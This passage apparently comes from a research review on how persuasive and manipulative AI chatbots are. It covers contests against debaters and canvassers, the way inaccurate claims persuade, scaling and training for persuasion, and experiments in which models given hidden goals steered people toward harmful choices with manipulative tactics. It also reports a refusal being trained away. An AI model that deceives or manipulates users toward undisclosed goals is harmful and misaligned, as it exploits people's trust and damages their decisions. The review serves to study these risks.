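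The human side ranged from amateurs to people who persuade for a living:

- **Random lay people.** The researchers recruited 132 persuaders through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.
- **Tournament winners.** Another 87 lay persuaders had come through a four-round online persuasion tournament. The tournament was their practice, and they learned only whether they had advanced.
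- **Elite debaters.** These 56 people had debated at world championship level. Each held about five practice conversations with real listeners, lasting an hour and a half in total, but got no feedback on how persuasive they had been.
- **Coached debaters.** In the second experiment, 43 elite debaters had a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record and see what the AI would have written at key moments.
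- **Professional canvassers.** For the third experiment, 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm. A typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations over a career. They earned £140 an hour, received the issues a week ahead and competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners.

The incentives were serious. Experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, and they competed for cash bonuses of £1,000.

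AI beat all five groups. Across the first two experiments, it moved listeners by an average of 13.9 percentage points compared with the control group. It led the elite debaters by 6.0 points and the coached debaters by 4.1. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved listeners by 6.9 points, and AI moved them by 5.9 points more. Among listeners who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups.

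A group's average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much persuaders within each group differed. They found little variation, and no individual who was more persuasive than the AI. This is some evidence that the averages weren't hiding anyone exceptional, but the elite debaters averaged only about 18 conversations each, too few to measure one person's skill precisely. The finding also covers only the kinds of people in the experiment, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

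In 71% of human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points, so the humans' choice of style does not explain why they lost.

### The AI at human speed

An unrestricted AI wrote almost 300 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. To find out how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added an AI to the second experiment that had to write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them.

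| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before reply | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

The restriction cost the AI 4.2 points and wiped out its lead over the coached debaters.

Keeping the messages short took some ingenuity, because the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers reset each model's target every day. If E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of its planned conversations already collected, then:

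target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Suppose E is 51 words and a model has averaged 71 over the first quarter of its conversations. Its new target is (51 − 0.25 × 71) / 0.75, or about 44 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. The AI matched the debaters' length on average, though individual messages could be longer or shorter.

The experiment limited the AI's speed and the length of its responses together, so we can't tell which mattered more. The restricted AI might still beat uncoached debaters, since it trailed the full-speed AI by 4.2 points and they trailed it by 6.0. But those figures come from two separate experiments, so the comparison is only weak evidence. For the same reason, we can't be sure that coaching caused the debaters' improvement of about two points.

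### More claims, true or false

The AI used its extra words mostly to make more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to pick out checkable claims and compare them with sources on the web. Claim density, the number of claims in a conversation, averaged about 37 for the unrestricted AI and 12 for the restricted one.

Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI's advantage over humans was close to zero. Listeners' ratings were consistent with this. Restricting the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, but lowered their sense of being understood by only about 7, and they rated the slower AI as more human.

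A correlation across groups is weaker evidence than a randomised test, because persuaders who make more claims may differ in other ways, and a listener who is already being persuaded may stay longer and hear more claims. The comparison with the restricted AI was randomised and supports the same conclusion, although the restriction changed more than the number of claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues also can't say why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little weight, more claims might raise the chance that a listener meets the one argument she cares about, or a long list might look like a strong case. Which explanation is right matters for autonomy, because a listener who finds a fact that bears on her decision is using her judgement, while one who is impressed by the length of the list is responding to something that tells her very little about the question.

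A rival explanation comes from the quiz experiments, where Liu and colleagues traced part of Claude's advantage to words of extreme certainty such as "absolutely" and "completely". But in Hackenburg's experiments the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for them didn't reduce its lead. Sounding certain may have helped in a quiz with right and wrong answers, but it doesn't explain the AI's success in arguments about policy.

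The most worrying result is that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The total number of claims predicted a group's effect better than the number of accurate claims. Listeners also seemed almost unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship to whether listeners thought their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

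A model that makes an inaccurate claim may just be wrong rather than deceptive. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. But the result suggests that a persuader who did want to deceive would meet little resistance, and it fits Anthropic's earlier finding that a model's arguments became more persuasive when it was allowed to invent evidence. The quiz takers who learned to distrust Claude sometimes knew the answer, so they could catch it arguing for the wrong one, but someone discussing an unfamiliar policy with a chatbot has no similar way to check its claims.

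### Donations, and the effect ten months later

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers competed to persuade listeners to donate from their £1 bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the charity, Save the Children, to suit the canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI to focus on the concrete results of a donation.

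Compared with a control conversation, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. Listeners also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

Linch objects that the researchers overstate this result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real giving. The canvassers' record supports the objection, since their firm's donors gave an average of about £36.50 each, more than thirty times the largest gift possible in the experiment. The donors also gave their own money, whereas the participants were giving away a bonus they had just received. The experiment does show that AI's lead extends from ratings to a real choice, but whether that lead would hold if people were asked for a sum they would miss is unknown.

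In September 2026 the researchers asked everyone to take a follow-up survey. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 listeners rated the statements again between five and ten months after their conversations, with a median of ten months. Most of the effect had gone:

| Persuader | Effect straight after | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

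The AI still had a small but detectable effect, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3 points. The humans had no detectable effect, and the AI's lead over them had fallen to 1.5 points. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the charity experiment.

Some of the persuasion was probably real, since it would be odd for any effect to remain after so long if listeners had only been telling researchers what they seemed to want to hear. But an AI whose effect on someone's views falls from 13 points today to 2 points next summer has not taken control of her opinions. Campaigns might not mind the decline, because they need the effect to last only until polling day. We also can't tell from one short conversation what happens when someone talks to the same AI every week, since repeated conversations might renew the effect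 or build on it.

### Against campaign advertisements

Voters are much more likely to see an advertisement than to spend fifteen minutes with a champion debater. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with advertisements. In August 2025, some American participants watched a 30-to-60-second video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state tuition fees at state colleges. Others discussed the policy with one of four chatbots.

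The chatbots raised the share of people supporting the policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video. These figures measure how many more people ended up on the persuader's side, so they aren't comparable with Hackenburg's average shifts on a 100-point scale. On a second issue, the chatbots raised opposition to a $15-an-hour federal minimum wage by 13.6 points. A technical fault left the video for this issue blank, so Chen and colleagues used a figure from their own earlier study. The advertisement had gained 9.7 points in that study, which they adjusted to 5.9 to allow for differences between the two samples. The chatbots' gain is larger than either figure, but the immigration result is more reliable because it comes from a direct comparison.

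The comparison is between a whole conversation and less than a minute of video. In a typical conversation, the chatbot wrote more than 600 words over seven turns and could respond to the participant. This is a fair comparison of two products a campaign might buy, but it doesn't isolate persuasive skill. It also leaves out an advertisement's main strength, which is that people see it without agreeing to a conversation.

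Other results from Chen and colleagues fit poorly with the claim-density explanation. They told some of the chatbots to persuade with information, using instructions that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had found to be the most effective of several strategies, but overall this made no difference. In a second experiment with newer models, the instructions made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Shifts were largest in conversations where the chatbot urged a concrete action, such as signing a petition, though a chatbot may be more likely to suggest this to someone who is already being persuaded.

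Both sets of findings could be right. Chen's chatbots all wrote at length, so ratings of how prominently they used evidence may have measured style more than the amount of information. That amount varied far more between Hackenburg's groups, because they included humans typing 50-word messages. The number of claims may therefore explain why AI out-persuades people, but not why one AI conversation is more persuasive than another. The conflict is still a good reason not to assume that a higher density of claims is always more persuasive.

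### What the contests leave out

All of these results about AI come from text, where a machine's speed is most useful. In speech, an AI would have to talk slowly enough for people to follow, so it would probably lose much of its advantage in how much it can say. Human persuaders might also gain from a face and a voice. Hackenburg and colleagues are cautious about this, since earlier experiments found that video was only slightly more persuasive than text in political messaging.

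The persuaders and listeners were also strangers to each other. A friend or family doctor can be more persuasive than a stranger in a debate, so these results don't show that an AI could out-persuade people the listener trusts. But the AI was a stranger too, and an AI adviser that someone had come to trust could have more influence than the measured effects suggest.

The listeners had also agreed to listen, which is why Tadepalli calls such experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Simon thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, but everyone in those subgroups had agreed to take part. The experiments also involved no decision with large consequences for the listener, such as changing jobs or handing over savings.

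Because of such gaps, Linch places current AI somewhere between a median person and a median professional at persuasion overall, despite its wins in experiments. Linch also notes that experiments can understate AI's ability, because ethical and practical limits make it hard for researchers to draw out everything a model could do. Someone using AI to defraud people would not feel bound by such limits.

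Success in one kind of persuasion may not carry over to another. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) reports nine automated persuasion tests on the same 15 models. Most of the tests used an AI in place of a human listener, and the tasks ranged from honest argument to playing a con artist. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight tests that gave consistent scores, the average correlation between two rankings was only 0.25. The rankings differ partly because some models refuse manipulative tasks, so a low score can reflect refusal rather than inability. None of the tests measured effects on people, but the results make it harder to treat persuasiveness as a single ability.

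### Does winning by volume count?

The AI may have won debates partly because it could write faster. Nobody in the experiment could copy and paste, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. The researchers needed these rules to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations. But a professional working online would normally have a file of prepared answers, and a debater who could send 300 polished words at once might close some of the gap.

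Writing quickly from a vast store of information is a real ability, and it would be strange to discount it because humans lack it. A campaign choosing between an AI and a team of canvassers cares about which one changes more minds.

The objection matters more for fears about superhuman manipulation, which usually involve an AI that understands its listener well enough to find words she can't resist. The experiments offer little evidence of that ability. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did about as well as coached debaters. Matching some of the world's best debaters under those limits is impressive, but it isn't superhuman. Linch's standard for superhuman persuasion requires a lead on several important dimensions, and these models have shown a clear lead on only one.

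The number of claims also makes it harder to say whether the persuasion was fair. Rational persuasion requires that listeners be able to inspect and reject the AI's claims, but a typical 14-minute conversation contained 37 of them, which leaves about 23 seconds to read, check and reply to each. If Ruth's adviser sent her claims about the growth fund at that rate, she could not check many of them before the next message arrived. That alone wouldn't make the adviser manipulative, because a conscientious adviser may also have a lot to tell her. But it would weaken the protection that evidence is supposed to give her, and listeners' failure to notice inaccurate claims suggests that they took most of what they read on trust. A useful next experiment would let listeners pause the conversation and look things up, to see how much of the AI's lead depends on their lack of time to check.

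## Does persuasive power grow with a model's capability or its knowledge of the listener?

If a more capable AI would be better at manipulating people, models should become more persuasive as their general ability grows, and a model should be more persuasive when it knows more about its listener. Experiments give both predictions some support. But knowing the listener has helped surprisingly little so far, and the effect of general ability is hard to separate from the effects of how developers train a model and what they tell it to do.

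### Bigger models

Size is a rough stand-in for a language model's general ability. Hackenburg and co-authors tested its effect on persuasion in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (PNAS, 2025). They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and showed them to 25,982 people. Larger models wrote more persuasive messages, but the gains shrank so quickly that the best models of the time were barely ahead of models a tenth of their size. Even that small lead seemed to come simply from writing coherently and staying on topic more often.

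A single message gives a model little chance to use any extra ability. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested 19 models in conversations with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month later, around 40% of the immediate effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

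The *Levers* team measured a model's scale by the amount of computation that went into its initial training. The largest model, Grok-3, had used an estimated 60,000 times as much as the smallest. On average, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.59 percentage points to a model's persuasive effect, with a plausible range of 1.07 to 2.13:

gain = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computation ÷ old computation)

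Doubling the computation would therefore add about half a point, and multiplying it by 100 would add 3.2 points. A gain of ten points would take almost two million times as much computation. The formula can't be trusted that far beyond the data, but it illustrates how slowly persuasion grows with scale.

The formula works much better for some models than for others. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same additional training, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 points. Among models that companies had finished training in their own ways, the same increase added only 0.32 points, and the uncertainty range included no effect. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, while Grok-3, trained with roughly 12 times the computation, moved them by 9.1. In a direct comparison, the same version of GPT-4o beat an August 2024 version of about the same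 size by 3.5 points, which is more than the formula predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation.

These results count against the idea that scale alone makes a model very persuasive, but they don't show that capability is unimportant. Developers also make models more capable through later training, and OpenAI doesn't disclose exactly how it trained the two versions of GPT-4o. The newer one may have been more capable, or it may just have learned a more persuasive style.

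### Training a model to persuade

Post-training is the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned language from a huge amount of text. *Levers* tested two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. One taught models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from earlier in the project. It added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

The other method resembles the search described earlier, in which an AI drafts many messages and sends the one it expects to work best. Using 56,283 conversations, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o, called a reward model, to predict how much a listener's opinion would move. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model chose one. This increased the persuasive effect of open models, which anyone can download and modify, by 2.32 points. The average increase for commercial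 models was only 0.63 points, perhaps because their draft replies were so similar that choosing among them made little difference.

With the predictor's help, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had used some 50 times as much computation. A campaign or fraudster with a modest budget could therefore get much of a large company's persuasive power without building a large model, and without any safeguards the company might impose.

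Instructions mattered about as much as training. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions, the simplest of which just told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, raising the average effect from about 8.3 points to 10.6. Two strategies that rely heavily on understanding the listener did worse than the simple instruction. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing. Moral reframing ties the argument to the listener's moral values.

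| Change | Percentage points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation | 1.59 |
| Predictor chooses replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Predictor chooses replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | 0.26 (may be chance) |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 |

The researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose combination of settings should have made them most persuasive. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for an average conversation. They moved people who had started out opposed by 26.5 points.

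### The cost in accuracy

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Overall, it was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the less persuasive August version. The 500 most persuasive conversations averaged 22 claims, of which six or seven (30%) were inaccurate, while the average conversation had fewer than six claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

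Scale was an exception, because among models with the same post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Imitating earlier conversations also improved accuracy, by almost five points, but did little for persuasion.

The inaccurate claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. After accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the inaccurate ones added to persuasion. They also told one large model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Anthropic's models did become more persuasive when they were allowed to invent evidence. Plausibly, a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of reliable ones and starts to guess. If so, a bank that rewarded its AI adviser only for winning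 customers over could make it less truthful without telling it to lie.

### Newer models

Models have clearly become more persuasive as they have become more capable. Hackenburg and colleagues' later comparison of AI with human experts notes that early systems could not match professional debaters. In 2026, AI beat debaters who included four world champions and 11 continental champions. The rate of improvement is less clear. The AI in that comparison moved listeners by 13.9 points, slightly less than the best combinations in the *Levers* experiments a year earlier, but the conversations were longer and covered different issues, so the two figures don't show a trend.

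*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that current reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are much better at persuasion than earlier generations. However, the listeners in its new tests were other language models. Training designed to make the listeners less vulnerable cut their shifts in opinion by up to 62%, so a persuader's score depends heavily on who is listening. A model might score well by exploiting weaknesses that people don't share. The finding fits the prediction that more capable models persuade better, but it is weak evidence about human listeners.

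In an October 2026 study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues started with a small open model whose tendency to refuse requests had already been weakened. It still refused to write persuasively, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied, and then on persuasive arguments. In the final stage, called preference optimisation, they showed it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to favour the argument in each pair that had changed more minds.

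The researchers randomly divided 835 Americans into five groups. Each person read texts on ten political issues and rated their agreement before and after each one.

| Text | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same model, then trained on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model, then trained on preferences as well | 0.185 |
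| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Training on persuasive arguments increased the persuasive effect by a modest but clear 0.30 standard deviations, while preference optimisation produced no detectable further increase. The small model changed opinions about three times as much as GPT-4 did, another sign that size matters less than training.

Imitation may have worked here, after failing in the *Levers* experiments, because this model had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, while the models in those experiments had already learned to hold a normal conversation. Some of the gain may have come from teaching this model to write a decent argument again, which would fit the PNAS finding about coherence and staying on topic.

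The study also has statistical problems. Its plan was not registered in advance, and the effects varied with people's initial opinions. In a follow-up analysis meant to account for that variation, GPT-4 came out well ahead of the neutral text for people with typical starting views. That result is hard to reconcile with the averages in the table, which are almost identical for GPT-4 and the neutral text and are safer to rely on.

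### What a profile adds

A persuader can learn about a listener from a profile prepared beforehand or from what the listener says in the conversation. Experiments on personalisation (fitting a message to what is known about the listener) mostly test the use of prepared profiles.

The *Levers* models sometimes received the listener's initial rating and a written explanation of it. In some versions, the models or the predictor also received nine other details, such as age, party and trust in AI. Hackenburg and colleagues found that this information added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point, whichever way they supplied it. This is surprising because the explanation told the AI why the listener held their view, which a good persuader would want to know.

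Smaller studies had suggested that personalisation was much more powerful. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and three colleagues staged debates with 900 participants. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. The same result is often given as an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion, because 64.4 divided by 35.6 is about 1.81. Dalmiere and colleagues convert that increase into standard deviations (d) so that they can compare it with other effects:

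d = ln(1.812) × √3 / π ≈ 0.33

If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points (a made-up figure), 0.33 standard deviations would be about 8 points, far more than the 0.43 points in the *Levers* experiments.

The two figures differ mainly because they come from different comparisons. The 81.2% comes from comparing GPT-4 that had personal information with human debaters who had none, so it combines the effect of the information with any advantage GPT-4 had anyway. The *Levers* experiments compared AI that had the information with AI that didn't, which isolates the effect of the information. The smaller study was also less precise. With 900 people spread over several conditions, only a large estimate is likely to be distinguishable from chance, so the estimates that attract attention tend to be too high.

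Sandra Matz and her colleagues (2024) did compare personalised AI messages with other AI messages. In four studies with 1,788 participants, ChatGPT wrote messages on topics such as exercise, protecting the environment and giving to charity. The personalised messages had more influence, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, though it was not necessarily large. The choice of topics may also partly explain why these results differ from those in *Levers*. People exercise for different reasons, so a message about companionship will suit some people and a message about health will suit others. On a question such as tax policy, the same strong fact may persuade nearly everyone.

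A profile can also add more to a written message than to a conversation, where people soon reveal what they think and even an AI without a profile can adapt to them. The small effect in the *Levers* experiments therefore shows how little a short profile added to a conversation, not how little it helps to understand the listener. But the format can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4's written messages in the October 2026 study did no better than neutral text, even though they drew on each reader's age, education, politics and account of a value that mattered to them.

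### Do models use what they learn?

If models adapt to people during a conversation, their approach should change with how people respond. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between five AI models and users with 15 response styles, such as arguing, telling anecdotes or venting. In half of the conversations, the models had no instruction to persuade. Almost every reply examined from that half still used at least one technique from a list of 40, although the list is broad enough to include giving a logical reason.

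The models appealed to logic in 69% of their replies. People answering the same questions on Reddit did so in only 23%, and drew more on negative emotions and personal experience. The models changed their approach with the topic, and gave far more encouragement in conversations about mental health. But apart from some extra support for emotional users, they used much the same mix of techniques whatever the user's style. The users were simulated, and a count of techniques would miss whether a model chose different logical arguments for different people. The results suggest only that models do not, by default, change their general approach much to suit the listener.

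Lack of information may not be the reason. In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, draws on dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. It lists what models can infer about people as a separate finding from their success against human experts. Even small text classifiers can guess some personality traits from chat logs better than chance. But knowing that Ruth is an introvert would help her bank's adviser only if introverts respond to different arguments and the adviser knows which ones. So far, there is better evidence that AI can learn such things about people than that it can use that knowledge to change their minds.

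### People argue less with an AI

Some of AI's persuasive power comes from how people behave when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a language model that always argued against their initial view. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was another participant. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

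In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many thought it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. It makes sense not to argue with something that can't change its mind, but arguing back is one of the main ways people test what they hear. Someone who stops doing it loses some of the protection that rational persuasion is supposed to offer.

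The same kind of model wrote the replies for both groups, so greater insight by the model can't explain the difference. It is a little less certain that arguing back explains it, because the researchers randomly assigned what people believed about their partner, but not how much they argued. People who are already starting to agree may argue less for that reason. The example topic was also minor, and people might defend their views on immigration or their savings more vigorously, whoever was talking to them.

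Tomaino's finding may help explain AI's lead over human persuaders. In the contests with debaters and canvassers, the AI's long, fast messages would have been a strong hint that it wasn't human. The version restricted to human speed and length seemed more human to listeners and persuaded them less. It made fewer claims, but listeners may also have argued back more because they thought it was a person. Nobody has tested this directly. The same effect probably can't explain the differences between models in the *Levers* experiments, since every persuader there was an AI.

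### How much is insight into the listener?

Comparing fixed messages with conversations gives a rough idea of how much an AI gains by responding to the individual. A 200-word message from GPT-4o had about 71% of the effect of a conversation with it, and for GPT-4.5 the figure was 66%. So about two thirds of the effect didn't depend on responding to the listener. The remaining third includes the effect of reading more text and hearing more claims, as well as any benefit from understanding the person, so insight into the individual probably accounts for well under a third of the effect of a short political conversation.

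Knowledge of people in general may matter more than knowledge of the individual listener. The predictor in the *Levers* experiments learned from thousands of earlier conversations which replies tended to change minds, and using it added 2.32 points of persuasion. It led the open models to make only 1.15 more claims per conversation. Elsewhere in the experiments, each extra claim went with about 0.30 points of persuasion, so these would explain only about 0.35 points of the gain. The rest must have come from choosing better replies in some other way. This is a simple form of psychological modelling, and it worked almost as well without a profile of the listener.

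None of these experiments gave an AI the kind of knowledge Ruth's adviser would have after handling her account for years. Nine details and a paragraph of explanation are a poor substitute. A better test would recruit volunteers who had used the same assistant for a year and let it use each volunteer's own history, a stranger's history or none. If it were much more persuasive with the volunteer's own history than with a stranger's, the advantage would have to come from understanding the individual.

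Another sign of change would be an AI that was clearly more persuasive than the best human experts when it replied at human speed, made no more claims than they did, and spoke to listeners who believed it was human. Researchers could also check whether models that score higher on tests of theory of mind gain more persuasive power from the same information about a listener. Personalisation has so far produced such small gains that even a rise to three or four points, in an experiment as large as *Levers*, would be a marked change.

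## Do models mislead and exploit people, and do people notice?

Researchers who study manipulation, rather than persuasion in general, ask three easily confused questions: what a model does when told to manipulate people, what it does when not told to, and which of its actions affect people. A model could follow an instruction to frighten its listeners and have no effect, or it could lead them into bad decisions without using any trick they would recognise.

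### A hidden goal, with and without tactics

In a March 2026 study, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, on 10,101 people. They ran separate experiments on public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India, nine in all.

The policy experiments covered proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In finance, people divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, typically a stronger one and one with fewer side effects. All participants rated their preference from 0 to 100 before and after the main task. They could then act on it by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and by putting some of their bonus towards a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements did not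 exist, but participants learned that only at the end.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. The first group talked to Gemini, which the researchers had told to push one option, hide that goal and use manipulative tactics. The second also talked to Gemini with a hidden goal, but the researchers didn't tell it to use manipulative tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The third group read cards that mostly favoured one side. If Ruth's bank gave its adviser a secret sales target but no instruction to manipulate her, her situation would be like the second group's.

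The researchers searched Gemini's replies in the policy experiments for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, disparaging a group of people, and casting doubt on the sources a listener relies on. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. In a separate set of simulated conversations, the rate was 1.9% when Gemini's job was just to help someone decide, and 22.3% when it had a hidden goal. So with only a goal, Gemini used some manipulative tactics without being told to. Another AI model did the counting, so these rates are approximate. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to be difficult.

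The effects on people followed a different pattern:

| | Gemini told to use tactics | Gemini with hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Strengthened existing view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| **Finance:** switched preferred fund | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Strengthened existing preference | 49% | 42% | 17% |
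| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Staked bonus on their choice | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| **Health:** switched supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Strengthened existing preference | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which can sound larger than they are. In finance, 327 people switched funds and 175 did not after talking to Gemini with tactics, compared with 153 and 282 after reading the cards:

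odds ratio = (327 ÷ 175) / (153 ÷ 282) ≈ 3.44

The odds of switching more than tripled, but the share of people who switched less than doubled, from 35% to 65%. The equivalent ratios were 2.10 for policy and 1.42 for health.

In policy, both versions of Gemini changed more views and won more signatures than the cards, though the small rise in donations could be due to chance. In finance, both changed more preferences and led more people to stake their bonus. In health, only the version with tactics beat the cards, and only at getting people to switch. These differences between subjects partly reflect how persuasive the cards were. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and were much more persuasive than the finance cards, so Gemini had less room to improve on them. Participants also found Gemini repetitive and poorly informed about health, perhaps because its safety training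 made it cautious on the subject.

Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed clearly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed clearly from each other in 5 of 12. In the policy and health experiments, Indians were more willing to sign, seek advice or give up money, although fewer of them strengthened their existing views. Results from one country may therefore not hold in another. But these comparisons combine all three experimental groups, including the people who read cards, so they don't show whether AI manipulates Indians more or less easily than anyone else.

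The most surprising result is that in policy conversations, Gemini used manipulative tactics in over three times as many replies when told to, yet was no more successful. One likely reason is that some tactics helped and others backfired. People were less likely to move toward Gemini's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged a group or cast doubt on their sources. Fear and guilt were among the tactics it used most, so much of the added manipulation may have been useless or counterproductive. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have turned to fear when a listener was already resisting. Another likely reason is that about 70% of its replies contained none of the eight tactics even when it was told to use them. With or without that instruction, Gemini spent most of the conversation making a one-sided case, which may account for most of the persuasion.

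The health results don't fit this explanation so well. In those conversations, 55% of people switched when the model was told to use tactics, compared with 41% when it wasn't. But the researchers didn't count tactics in the health conversations, and people rated the instructed version as more knowledgeable and helpful, so it may just have argued with less restraint.

A smaller experiment had results consistent with the policy and finance ones. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product the person didn't need or a habit of self-blame. Participants discussed the decisions with a neutral AI, an AI with a hidden goal of steering them to a harmful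 option, or an AI with the same kind of goal and a list of established psychological tactics.

| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

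(The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral AI and 62.3% for the one with a hidden goal, which would not change the conclusion.)

The list of tactics added no detectable effect, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest one. Participants also had nothing at stake in the decisions, and people may take a chatbot's advice more readily when they aren't risking money or a friendship. Still, the two studies suggest that looking for textbook tricks is a poor way to find harmful conversations. An adviser that recommends the wrong thing in a friendly, reasonable tone may do as much damage as one that bullies.

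### Talking people into conspiracy theories

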